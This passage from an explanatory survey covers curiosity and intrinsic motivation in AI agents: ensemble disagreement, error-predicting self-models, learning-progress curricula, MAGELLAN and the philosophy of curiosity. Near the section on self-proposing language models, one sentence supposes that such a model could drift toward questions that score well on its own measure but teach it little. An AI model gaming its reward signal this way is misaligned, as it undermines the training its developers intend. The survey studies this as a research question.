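The average prediction is 0.54, which has an entropy of 0.995 bits. The individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.4 × 0.469 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.716 bits. The difference is 0.28 bits, the same information gain that the robot calculated from its belief of 0.4. The subtraction removes the randomness that all the models predict. For example, if all ten models have learned that a coin is fair, every prediction is 0.5, both entropies are 1 bit, and the difference is zero.

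Many systems use the variance of the predictions instead, which is simpler to compute. It behaves similarly. If the models' estimates were spread out like the robot's beliefs about the coin, their variance would fall from 0.083 before the first toss to about 0.0002 after a thousand. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, list several such methods and point out their practical advantage over measuring prediction error, which requires constant access to the real next state. An agent that uses disagreement can therefore compare imagined plans and pick the one that leads to the most uncertain predictions. One example in the survey *World Models* (2026) is Plan2Explore, which explores this way without a task and can then adapt quickly to new tasks.

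*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) used disagreement to train a simulated car. It attached a set of small predictors to one full DreamerV3 world model. The world model summarises each situation partly by 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so each predictor gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 probabilities for their next values. The reward is the variance of each probability across the predictors, averaged over all 1,024. Training the predictors doesn't alter the world model, so its summaries can't drift in a way that makes disagreement artificially large or small.

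The car explored one simulated town for 500,000 steps with no other reward. Khanzada and Kwon then tested it in a second town, first without further learning and then after 10,000 steps of training on lane following and collision avoidance. For comparison, they trained other cars using either prediction error or random network distillation as the reward. Random network distillation rewards the car where one network still fails to imitate another whose random parameters are fixed. They report that the car trained on disagreement drove more robustly in the new town before any further training, and avoided collisions robustly afterwards. All three kinds of car had the same world-model design and the same amount of experience, so the reward is the most likely cause of the difference.

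In the comparison of 24 rewards, disagreement was among the best on 25 simulated movement tasks, where many methods matched an agent trained on the tasks themselves, but it was not among the best in Craftax. On visual tasks with many steps that depend on one another, the strongest method was *Never Give Up*, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. So in 2026 disagreement is one of several strong options, and the best choice depends on the environment and on what the agent senses.

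Some newer systems try to avoid training several models. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses one model that turns random noise into possible futures, draws several futures from it, and treats them as if they came from different models. The paper uses their variance as a practical bonus for exploring and doesn't present it as an exact estimate of uncertainty. If a single model has learned that a coin is fair, half its imagined tosses will land heads and half tails, so the variance will stay high forever. Ten separate models that had learned the same thing would agree, because each would predict a 0.5 chance of heads. The variance among one model's samples therefore mixes ignorance with randomness, which disagreement between models was supposed to separate.

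A measure of disagreement can also discourage curiosity, if it is subtracted from the agent's reward instead of added. *World Models* describes a method called MOPO that subtracts a multiple of the disagreement, so that the agent avoids situations its models can't predict.

### A second network that predicts the first one's errors

To predict where an agent's single world model will be wrong, a designer can train a second network on the model's past errors. This network learns to predict the error from the situation and the action taken. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan explored this idea in the 2000s with robots that predicted their own errors. The robots used these predictions to look for improvement rather than large errors as such. Haber and colleagues cite that work and Schmidhuber's as the origins of their system, but they used deep networks and trained the world model and the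 error predictor together while the agent explored.

The agent lives in a square room ten metres across with one or two objects, drawn from sixteen shapes such as cones and cylinders. It sees through a forward-facing camera. It can move forwards or backwards, turn, and apply forces and twists to any object in view and within two metres. An agent that acts at random hardly ever touches an object, so it mostly experiences its own movement past bare walls.

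In the main version, the world model infers the agent's action from the images before and after it and from the neighbouring actions. This is easier than predicting every pixel of the next image, but it still requires the network to learn how movements and pushes change the scene. Training is meant to reduce a number called the loss. For any proposed action, the second network, the self-model, estimates how likely the world model's loss is to fall in each of several ranges at each of the next T steps. Both networks use twelve layers to process images.

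To act, the agent draws 1,000 random actions and scores each one by adding up the expected losses:

σ(a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> c × p<sub>i</sub>(c | a),

where *i* runs over the next T steps, *c* over the levels of loss, and p<sub>i</sub>(c | a) is the self-model's probability for level *c* at step *i*. It then picks an action with probability proportional to e<sup>βσ(a)</sup>, where β is a fixed number that controls how strongly it favours high scores. If β is 2, an action whose score is one unit higher is about seven times as likely.

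At first the agent mostly moves about, and the world model's loss falls as the model learns the effects of that movement. Then the loss rises because the agent has begun to seek out the object. With two objects and a self-model that looks 40 steps ahead, the loss rises a second time as the agent gathers both objects and plays with them together. This last stage didn't appear when the self-model looked only five steps ahead. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) found in a companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, that 20 steps weren't enough either.

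For comparison, Haber and colleagues trained the same world model on the experience of an agent that acted at random. They also ran agents in which the image-processing part of the world model kept its random initial weights. The main results with one object in the room were:

| Measure | Random actions | Self-model chooses | Self-model chooses, image processing frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in reach and in view | 0.4% | 61.1% | 47.9% |
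| Inferring own forward movement, no object in reach | 96.0% | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Inferring own forward movement, object in reach | 90.4% | 95.9% | 69.2% |
| Inferring the force applied to an object | 42.1% | 51.1% | 33.1% |
| Inferring the twist applied to an object | 41.3% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| Recognising which of 16 objects is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Training with two objects widened the gap in recognition to 39.7% against 16.1%. The agent gained a lot on objects and lost very little on movement, although it spent much less time practising movement alone. These 2018 scores are outdated, but they are still good evidence that an agent can find more useful training data by seeking out its world model's errors than by acting at random.

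They are weaker evidence for a self-model. Every control in the table either acted at random or had an impaired world model, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the second network from the benefit of directed exploration in general. An agent rewarded for disagreement might have learned to play just as well.

The agent also had some help in finding the objects. In the one-object version, the self-model only had to predict whether the loss would exceed a single threshold, which Haber and colleagues tuned so that the agent would attend to objects. They say the exact value seems to matter little, as long as nearly all losses from play lie above it and nearly all losses from movement lie below it. But setting such a threshold requires knowing in advance roughly how large the losses from play will be.

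The self-model predicts only loss. It does not predict how much practice would reduce that loss or whether a better prediction would help with any task. For example, the agent with frozen image processing played with the object in almost half of all frames, yet it inferred the forces less accurately than the world model trained on random actions. It kept seeking high loss even though it was poorly equipped to learn from what it found.

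If the delivery robot had this system and a coin, its self-model would soon predict, correctly, that the world model's loss on each toss will be 1 bit. The robot would then choose the coin because its self-model is accurate. Haber and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An agent that presses an object straight into the floor sees no change however hard it presses, so no world model could infer the force from the images. They tried a variant that predicts a compressed version of the next image, a technique meant to reduce this problem, but couldn't tell whether it solved it. The agent using this variant played with the object in only 12.8% of frames.

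The term "self-model" may also overstate what the network does. The score σ(a) is the sum of the losses that the agent expects after an action, given how it tends to behave. In reinforcement learning, a sum like this, with reward in place of loss, is called an action value, and many ordinary agents learn one. The companion paper calls the same kind of network a "loss model". The network is still a separate self-model, but about as minimal as one could be.

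### Subtracting the error that will remain

A second network becomes more useful if the agent subtracts the network's predicted error from the actual error instead of seeking out high predicted error. Schmidhuber took a step in this direction in another 1991 paper, which rewarded improvement in the world model. In the simplest form, the program measures the world model's error on an observation before and after training on it, and rewards the agent by the amount the error fell. Watching coin flips then brings little reward on average, because training doesn't make them more predictable.

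Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward, the total fall in error over everything the agent has observed so far. Computing it directly would mean re-testing the world model on the whole of its history after every update. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation falls from 7 to 5, then to 2, then to 0. The separate falls are 2, 3 and 2, and their sum is just the first error minus the last. The reward for an observation *x* at time *t* can therefore be

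r = e<sub>t</sub>(x) − e<sub>final</sub>(x),

where e<sub>t</sub>(x) is the world model's error now and e<sub>final</sub>(x) is the error that will remain when training is over. Setting the second term to zero gives back the plain prediction-error reward, which amounts to assuming that nothing in the world is random.

Nobody can measure the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update, the program measures the world model's new error and trains the critic to predict it from the situation and action. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic's task is easier than the world model's, since the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict.

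They tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a fresh random pattern on every visit. The best possible prediction for a random cell has an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, the world model's error on the learnable half was:

| Reward for exploring | Remaining error |
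|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that sought prediction error stayed among the random cells and learned almost nothing. The critic came within 5% of the true noise level there after about 400 steps, and the agent using it spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement did worse than one with no reward, probably because a single measurement before and after an update is so noisy. However, the grid was designed to trap agents that seek prediction error. It also has no obstacles, which is why random movement does so well. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the critic with camera images or in a complex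 world.

Hou and colleagues instead use a second network to predict how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is that prediction minus the current error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They also prove that using the error of one saved copy of the old world model in place of the prediction doesn't give the same guarantee, because the difference can be negative even when the agent has learned something. The proof requires an average over possible parameter settings, which a second network or a set of several world models could approximate.

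### Whether the second network does anything that disagreement doesn't

The methods differ in when they give an estimate and in what they keep:

| Method | Available before acting | What the design stores about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | No | Nothing apart from the world model and the habits that the reward produces |
| Disagreement | Yes | Uncertainty, in the differences among several world models |
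| Error-predicting network | Yes | Expected errors, in a component of their own |

Hou and colleagues compared disagreement with their own error-predicting method in the valley. Without noise, disagreement was clearly ahead: the agent that used it visited 91.2% of the regions, while the agent with the error predictor visited 76.5%. With noise, the figures were 61.0% and 67.0%. Noise reduced the error predictor's coverage less, but its result under noise varied by about 15 points either way over only five runs, so its six-point lead could easily be chance. Bhaskara and Wang left disagreement out of their experiment because they wanted to compare rewards that need only one world model.

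A better reason to use an error predictor is that it can require less computation. It adds one network, while measuring disagreement may require several complete world models. The difference is smaller if a designer attaches small predictors to a shared world model, as Khanzada and Kwon do.

An error predictor can also reveal mistakes that all the models share. If the lift follows a weekly timetable and every model is too simple to represent one, all ten will settle on the same wrong average and their disagreement will vanish. The errors will continue, and a network trained on them could learn that they are worst on Mondays. That would help a robot decide when to trust its predictions, but it would help less with deciding what to explore, since more rides wouldn't improve models that can't represent the timetable. And if a world model outputs accurate probabilities, its expected error can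 be calculated directly from them. A prediction of 0.5, for example, implies an expected error of 1 bit, so a second network would add nothing.

Disagreement among several world models probably works better than an error predictor in places the agent has never been. The error predictor has no errors from those places to learn from, so it has to extrapolate from familiar ones, and *World Models* warns that a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The models also have to extrapolate, but training hasn't forced them to do it in the same way, so they can disagree.

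A designer who wants to estimate the value of information, and not just its quantity, can use several world models in place of a belief state. The robot starts with equal weight on each of its ten models, imagines a trial of the lift, and reweights the models by how well they predicted each possible result. After an imagined success, the four optimistic models hold two thirds of the weight. This matches the robot's updated belief in priority, so the trial is again worth 0.054 per delivery. The estimate can still be wrong, because ten networks trained on the same rides may not represent the real range of possibilities.

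An error predictor can't replace them in this calculation. It estimates how wrong the world model will be, but not what the robot would believe after seeing the result. A lift with a 0.54 chance of success and a lift with a 0.46 chance have the same expected error, 0.995 bits, so the robot can't tell from that figure which lift would deliver more parcels on time.

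## Estimating which practice will improve the agent

In the calculations so far, a trial run of the lift gives the robot information about the lift but doesn't change the robot's abilities. Practice usually changes those too. Suppose the trial run also teaches the robot to line up with the lift doors sooner, which raises the lift's chance of success by 5 percentage points whether or not the robot has priority. After a successful trial, that chance is 0.75 instead of 0.70, and the robot takes the lift. After a failed trial, it is about 0.40, so the robot still takes the ramp, which has a 0.60 chance of success. The expected chance of success is then 0.54 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.681, so the trial is worth 0.081 per later delivery instead of 0.054.

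A robot that saw the same results without improving would gain only 0.054, so the extra 0.027 isn't value of information. But improving at the lift without learning how the trial went would be worth nothing, because the lift's chance of success would be 0.59, still below the ramp's 0.6. A designer therefore can't value the information and the skill separately and add the two figures.

### Putting skill into the calculation

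An attempt at the fire door saves the robot ten minutes if it succeeds and wastes five if it fails, so at a success rate of 0.6 it saves four minutes on average. If the robot knows this rate exactly, the expected value of sample information from further attempts is zero. But if an hour of practice would raise the rate to 0.8, each later attempt would save seven minutes on average, three more than before. Over ten trips through the door tomorrow, the practice would save an extra thirty minutes.

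To include such gains, the designer lets the training activity change what later actions achieve:

Value(e) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p(o | e) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ | o, e) u<sub>e</sub>(a, θ) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ) u(a, θ).

The only new symbol is u<sub>e</sub>(a, θ), the utility of action *a* for the agent as it will be after the activity. If practice doesn't change the agent, u<sub>e</sub> equals u and the formula reduces to the old one. If practice makes the agent worse at something, the activity's expected value can be negative even if the agent reasons perfectly. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that looking at evidence doesn't change the agent's options.

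A gain in skill can also give value to a trial that had none. The robot that assigns priority a probability of only 0.2 had no reason to make a single trial run, because even a success left the lift at 0.557. With the 5-point improvement, a success raises the lift to 0.607, just above the ramp, and the trial is worth about 0.003 per delivery.

The world model can still include the robot's success rate at the door, with practice as an action that changes it. The size of that change is hard to estimate. A success rate of six in ten describes the robot's current competence, but predicting the effect of another hour of practice requires a learning curve.

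### Future progress and past progress

To define learning progress exactly, write P(m; π) for the chance that an agent with policy π succeeds at task *m*, and π<sub>t</sub> for its policy now. Its progress over the next *n* rounds of training is

LP<sub>n</sub>(m) = P(m; π<sub>t+n</sub>) − P(m; π<sub>t</sub>).

The agent needs this number before it trains, but the first term can only be measured afterward. An engineer could train many copies on different schedules and keep the best schedule, but that means repeating all of the training for each one. Most systems instead use the agent's most recent progress, P(m; π<sub>t</sub>) − P(m; π<sub>t−n</sub>), and assume that the next stretch of practice will improve the agent about as much as the last one did.

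The assumption is often reasonable, because skills tend to improve over many sessions. Suppose the delivery robot has these records:

| Task | Success rate last week | Success rate now | Past progress | Most that practice could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the fire door | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Docking at the charger | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Opening a parcel locker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

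Ranking tasks by past progress puts docking first, although the robot has almost nothing left to gain there, and the locker last, although the robot may be one good session away from its first success. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out that a past measurement describes an earlier version of the learner and gives no grounds for choosing among tasks at which the learner has never succeeded.

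Noise is another problem. If the robot estimates each rate from 20 attempts, and its true rate stays at one half, two successive estimates will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time, so its apparent progress at the door could be luck. More attempts or longer averages reduce the noise, but longer averages also include more out-of-date results.

Many systems use absolute learning progress, which measures the size of a change but ignores its direction. If the robot's success rate at the door fell from 0.6 to 0.4, it has probably forgotten something that practice would restore. A system using absolute progress therefore favours practising skills that have declined, but it also favours those whose measured success rate dropped by chance.

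Even a perfect forecast of progress on each task wouldn't always tell the agent what to practise. Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one doesn't affect performance on the others, and practising one doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. Without those conditions, the value of practising *m* is

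Σ<sub>m′</sub> w(m′) E[ LP(m′; m) ] + E[ weighted progress in all later rounds, given practice on *m* now ],

where LP(m′; m) is the progress on task *m′* that one round of practice on *m* produces, and w(m′) is how much task *m′* matters. The weights are where the agent's goals come in. For the robot, a 10-point rise in its success rate at the door saves 1.5 minutes per attempt, so the weight depends on how many times it will use the door. A rise of 10 points on a door that nobody uses has no value, however fast the robot is improving. Learning progress is thus a rate of improvement, and an agent has to combine it with its goals to get the value of practice.

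### The strategic student

Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer described the choice among tasks as the problem of a strategic student, who must divide limited study time among several topics to get the highest average mark. Under some conditions, the best plan is to study the topics from easiest to hardest. For more general cases, they proposed treating the choice as a bandit problem, in which each topic is an option and the payoff from studying it for a while is the learning progress it brings.

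The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) lists several problems that fit this description. The "topics" can be environments, regions of a function, teachers or ways of representing a problem. Lopes and Oudeyer also used the same algorithm to choose among ways of exploring, picking whichever one was helping the agent learn fastest how its environment behaved. The agent could choose only at the start of each episode.

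The student's bandit differs from the robot's choice between the ramp and the lift, because the payoffs run out. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) points out that an exercise stops bringing progress once the student has become good enough at it. The program therefore gives recent payoffs more weight than old ones, for example with the rule

w<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>old</sub> + α(r − w<sub>old</sub>),

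where *w* is the estimated payoff of a task, *r* is the progress just measured, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at one half, a task with an estimated payoff of 0.10 that then brings no progress falls to 0.05 after one session and 0.025 after two. The student also has to try other tasks at random now and then, since it can't notice that a task has become learnable unless it attempts it.

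This design stores one or two numbers per task. These numbers describe the learner, so they are a model of its competence, but a robot with three skills needs only a short list to store them. The method fails when there are so many tasks that the agent will attempt most of them only a few times.

### MAGELLAN

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) dealt with that case in *MAGELLAN*. Their agent is a language model with 248 million parameters that learns to act in a text game through reinforcement learning. A second part of the system estimates how likely the agent is to succeed at any goal, including goals it has never tried. They call this part metacognitive, meaning it concerns the agent's own abilities.

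The game, Little-Zoo, contains furniture, water, seeds, and baby animals. An instruction might be "grasp the rabbit" or "grow the lion". The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by bringing it a grown plant, and a carnivore by bringing it a grown herbivore. The shortest solutions take 2 actions for grasping, 4 for growing a plant, 7 for a herbivore, and 10 for a carnivore. An attempt ends after about one and a half times as many actions as the shortest solution takes.

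A goal is an instruction plus a set of objects in the scene, which gives nearly 20 million goals. Most are impossible, and it sometimes takes knowledge to see why. An agent told to grow a coyote will fail if the scene has water and a baby cow but no seed, because nothing can feed the cow. In the training sets, 80% of goals were impossible, so an agent that picks goals at random spends most of its time on impossible ones. Of all the goals, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% plants, 0.7% herbivores and 0.1% carnivores.

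The estimator works as follows:

1. The program gives the language model a description of the goal and the scene, and takes the internal representation that the model forms at the last word.
2. A small network with 128 units turns this representation into an estimated probability of success, C<sub>θ</sub>(g), where *g* is the goal and θ stands for the estimator's parameters.
3. The program trains the estimator on the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent attempts, drawing the newest ones more often.
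4. Each time it updates the estimator, it saves a copy of the parameters and keeps the last 100 copies.
5. To estimate progress on a goal, it asks the newest and the oldest copy for their predictions and takes the difference: |C<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(g) − C<sub>θ<sub>t−N</sub></sub>(g)|.

The agent then chooses goals in proportion to this difference. At first it chooses entirely at random, and the random share falls to 20% as training goes on.

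The saved copies let the program estimate how good the agent used to be at a goal it hadn't attempted at the time. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing carrots also raises the estimate for tomatoes. Gaven and colleagues found that their agent began to choose herbivore goals soon after it started on plants. An agent that tracked each goal separately tended to get stuck on one kind of goal before moving to the next.

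This design has a weakness, because the difference between two copies measures how much the estimator has changed, which may not match how much the agent has changed. At the start of training, the estimated chance of success was about 0.5 for every goal. When the estimate for an impossible goal falls from 0.5 to 0, the program records absolute progress of 0.5, although the agent has learned nothing about reaching that goal. Choosing goals at random early in training limits the harm.

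Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four older ways of measuring absolute learning progress:

| Method | Where the competence estimate comes from | Needs extra test episodes | Needs people to group the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Regular tests on every goal | Yes, very many | No |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Regular tests on a sample from each group | Yes | Yes |
| Online-ALP | Recent practice on each goal | No | No |
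| EK-Online-ALP | Recent practice on each group | No | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | A learned estimator | No | No |

"EK" stands for expert knowledge. The groups were the game's real categories, and all the impossible goals were in a group of their own. Gaven and colleagues say these methods would have failed completely if the impossible goals had been mixed in with the others.

Gaven and colleagues' first experiment measured how accurately each method tracked an agent's competence over 50,000 episodes, with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 goals. They used EK-Eval-ALP as the reference, which ran 2,048 tests per group after every 1,000 training episodes. MAGELLAN's errors were similar to those of the methods with expert groups, and it needed no tests. They also describe MAGELLAN as on a par with Eval-ALP, but they assumed Eval-ALP's error would be zero because running it would have taken too much computation.

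In the main experiment, agents trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached at least 90% success in every category, including carnivores. EK-Online-ALP learned faster because its random exploration picked a group first, so it spent little time on impossible goals. Online-ALP never mastered the carnivores. It was at a disadvantage because its record for each goal has room for 100 attempts, but 500,000 episodes allow an average of only 20 per goal.

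They also checked the estimates on goals that the agents hadn't trained on. The figures are the average difference between the predicted and the actual success rate:

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

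Online-ALP gives every new goal an estimate of zero, so it scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agents couldn't grow them. MAGELLAN overestimated how well its agents would do on new carnivore goals, so its estimates were least reliable for the hardest and rarest skill.

Finally, they stopped one training run at ten different points, replaced all the goals with new ones, and continued for 50,000 episodes with each method. Averaged over the ten tests, agents that chose goals at random got worse, Online-ALP improved a little, and MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP improved most, with almost identical learning curves. MAGELLAN had its clearest advantage over the methods without expert groups when the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, because it treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones. When the agent had stopped making progress on anything, the estimates didn't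 help it choose goals, and the expert groups helped more.

Gaven and colleagues conclude that MAGELLAN was the only method that let the agent fully master a large and changing set of goals. This is true if we exclude the method that relied on human grouping of goals. They used a small language model and a fully predictable environment, Little-Zoo, and advise against generalising the results to real-world learning.

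### How separate the estimator has to be

An appendix to *MAGELLAN* compares designs in which the estimator and the acting part share more or less of the network. All of them keep the original weights of the language model fixed and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust what the model does. All of them also have the small network that outputs the probability of success. They differ in who gets an adapter and what trains it:

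| Design | Hardest kind of goal learned |
|---|---|
| Separate adapters for acting and for estimating | Carnivores |
| One shared adapter, trained for both purposes | Herbivores |
| One shared adapter, trained only for acting | Herbivores |
| An adapter for acting, while the estimator uses the original language model | Plants |

The last design did worst. A language model's original representations of goals evidently aren't well suited to predicting what this agent can do, so the estimator needs representations that change as the agent learns. In the second design, the shared adapter ended up grouping goals much as the separate adapters did, except that it put the carnivore goals with the impossible ones. Gaven and colleagues infer that acting and estimating can share a representation, but that learning is then slower. They also say that separate adapters made training more stable.

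This experiment is some of the most direct evidence about whether an agent's model of its own competence should be separate. It favours separation as an engineering choice but doesn't show that separation is necessary. The designs with a shared adapter still learned to grow herbivores, and they might have learned the rest with more training or a larger adapter. All four designs also had a dedicated output for competence, so the experiment compared only degrees of separation. It didn't test an agent that estimates its competence using an ordinary world model that predicts the results of its actions.

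### Progress that doesn't show yet

Measured progress misses some kinds of learning. Suppose a storeroom has a keypad with 100 possible codes. After the robot tries 40 wrong codes, its success rate is still zero, so its measured progress is zero too. But its chance of success on the next attempt has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 60, and it can be certain of opening the door within 60 more attempts.

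Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress and tested whether it guides people. In an online game, 175 undergraduates played alchemists who could try to make any of six potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose a potion, picked two or four ingredients in order, and saw whether the flask filled. The recipes never changed and the feedback was always correct, so each failure ruled out one sequence. There were 12 possible sequences for the short recipes and 24 for the long ones. For a potion that a player hadn't yet made, the measure was

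1 − (different sequences tried ÷ possible sequences),

and it dropped to zero once the player found the recipe. It therefore gives the share of possibilities still to be tested.

Molinaro and colleagues fitted five models to the players' choices of potion. All of them used the player's success rate so far, and some added other factors. On average, the model that added latent progress accounted for 0.63 of the players' behaviour, and a version that also factored in whether some recipes were built from others accounted for 0.22. The model that added ordinary learning progress accounted for 0.12. Players tended to choose potions they hadn't mastered but were close to solving.

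A player who keeps choosing the same potion will also shorten its list of untested sequences, so habit could have produced part of this result. Molinaro and colleagues checked this by adding a tendency to repeat choices to their models, which improved the fit but didn't change how the models compared. But the game was built to make latent progress easy to calculate, and their formula wouldn't work for a task with unlimited possible solutions, which is closer to what opening a heavy door involves.

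They suggested that artificial agents should use latent progress, and knew of none that did. Latent progress comes from the agent's knowledge of the problem and its memory of what it tried. A robot that plans over belief states already has both in its beliefs. For the keypad, those beliefs are a list of codes that might still be right, and the list gets shorter after each failure. In a case like this, the belief state can supply latent progress without a separate estimate of competence.

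### Language models that choose their own exercises

Developers of language models also face the strategic student's problem, because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes the common approach, which is to estimate the learning value of each training problem, usually from its difficulty, and use the most valuable problems more often. According to the paper, this doesn't ensure that the problems are varied or that they help with what the model will be used for. Similarly, the robot can't tell from its learning progress whether anyone uses the door.

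*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the bandit idea. Its method sorts training problems into categories, such as mathematics, coding and planning, and keeps a running estimate of the value of training on each one. It updates the estimates from the model's measured performance and gives old results less and less weight because the model keeps changing. The training program stores these estimates, and the language model never represents them.

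In other systems the model writes the problems as well:

- ***Absolute Zero* (2025)** trains one model both to propose tasks and to solve them, with an environment that checks the tasks and answers. The model gets a reward for proposing tasks from which it should improve, so the system aims at expected progress.
- ***Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025)** has a proposer that writes questions on a given topic and a solver that answers them. It builds on earlier work in robotics, in which the proposer earned a reward when the solver failed. As *SPELL* (2025) describes the language version, the reward comes from agreement among the model's own answers in arithmetic, and from tests that the proposer writes in coding.
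- ***Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025)** has one model act as both challenger and solver. The program scores several answers to each challenge, then adjusts a single set of parameters to improve both roles at once.

These systems measure different things about the learner, and only the first aims at improvement itself. Failing a question doesn't show whether it is hard or impossible. Agreement shows that the model answers consistently, but those answers may be wrong. A model that writes its own questions might drift towards ones that score well on its measure but teach it little.

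They also show that an agent can choose its own curriculum with little separation between proposing tasks and solving them. When one network does both, it stores whatever it has learned about which tasks suit it in the same parameters it uses to answer. The training program measures the results of current attempts and rewards the proposer accordingly. Over time the proposer may learn to write tasks of the right difficulty. It would then represent the solver's competence implicitly, without producing an estimate that an engineer could read.

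### A teacher outside the learner

A pupil can benefit from practice without estimating which exercise will help most, if a good teacher makes that estimate. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* treats the teacher's choice of exercises as a bandit problem. The tutoring program chooses an exercise, measures the pupil's progress, and uses the result to choose the next one. Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, ZPDES, which orders exercises to maximise each pupil's learning progress.

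The same arrangement works for machines. Pappalardo and colleagues built a scheduler that decides which of 256 text goals an agent should practise in Craftax. The scheduler tracks the agent's success rate and recent progress on each goal. Before training starts, a language model outside the agent reads descriptions of the goals and the agent and makes two sets of judgements. The first covers which skills would help with which others. The scheduler can then give a goal extra weight if progress on it should help with something more important.

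The second set of judgements is for cases like the parcel locker, where the agent has no successes to measure progress by. For each goal, the language model lists other skills that would show the agent is ready. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.2 to the locker being learnable from scratch and 0.8 to the robot's success at gripping handles. If the robot succeeds at gripping handles half the time, its readiness is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and that number rises as its gripping improves.

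Pappalardo and colleagues first had the scheduler aim at a single difficult goal. After about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs, the success rates were:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collecting 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Placing a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar results, but the second reached them sooner. Agents that practised only the target had a final success rate of zero on all four targets. Most of the benefit came from the judgements about which skills help with others. Some of the benefit remained when the goals in those judgements were randomly shuffled, but in the successful runs the shuffled judgements happened to favour a useful early skill.

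When all 256 goals mattered equally, the judgements sped up early learning slightly but made little difference by the end. They helped more when the agent could use skills it had learned for other goals, with an average success rate of 31.3% against 25.5%. Much of the value of a good forecast therefore depends on how much learning one skill helps with another.

This is strong evidence that an agent can follow a good programme of practice without representing its own competence, as long as the scheduler represents it. Even MAGELLAN's estimator could probably run outside the agent, because it learns from descriptions of goals and records of success or failure, which an external scheduler could also receive. Whether its estimates count as a *self*-model then depends on whether the estimator is considered part of the agent.

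The estimate is still needed after it is moved, and moving it changes which system has the drive to learn. A robot that practises the door because a scheduler sent it there is following instructions. To choose for itself how to spend a free hour, it needs at least an estimate of how much the hour would improve each skill, and a way to weigh that against reading the file or testing the lift. For the door, the charger and the locker, a few entries in its world model could be enough. With thousands of tasks, most of which it has never tried, it would need a way to generalise from those it has tried, and a trained estimator is the best-tested one.

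## Whether curiosity requires awareness of one's own ignorance

An infant rat in a new maze explores the corridors and corners without a teacher or scheduler directing it, and its brain builds a map of the maze as it explores. Philosophers and comparative psychologists disagree about whether the rat must in some sense be aware that it doesn't know the maze. The delivery robot raises the same question of whether an agent can seek information without representing its own ignorance.

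### The argument from metacognition

Metacognition is cognition about cognition, such as noticing that one has forgotten a name. Curiosity seems to involve it, because people usually define curiosity as a desire to know something. Some philosophers use this definition to argue against itself:

1. If curiosity is a desire to know, a curious creature must represent its own knowledge.
2. Rats and human infants are curious.
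3. Rats and human infants can't represent their own knowledge.
4. Therefore, curiosity isn't a desire to know.

There is good evidence for the second premise. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes rats that had gone 24 hours without food but still explored the fresh bedding in their cages before eating. Other rats, neither hungry nor thirsty, crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new areas. Rhesus monkeys worked at a puzzle of six catches and levers until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that it held no food.

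The third premise is less certain. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, an undated manuscript on the philosopher Peter Carruthers's faculty page, points out that researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent mental states as such. It concludes that no independent evidence supports crediting rats or bees with a desire to know.

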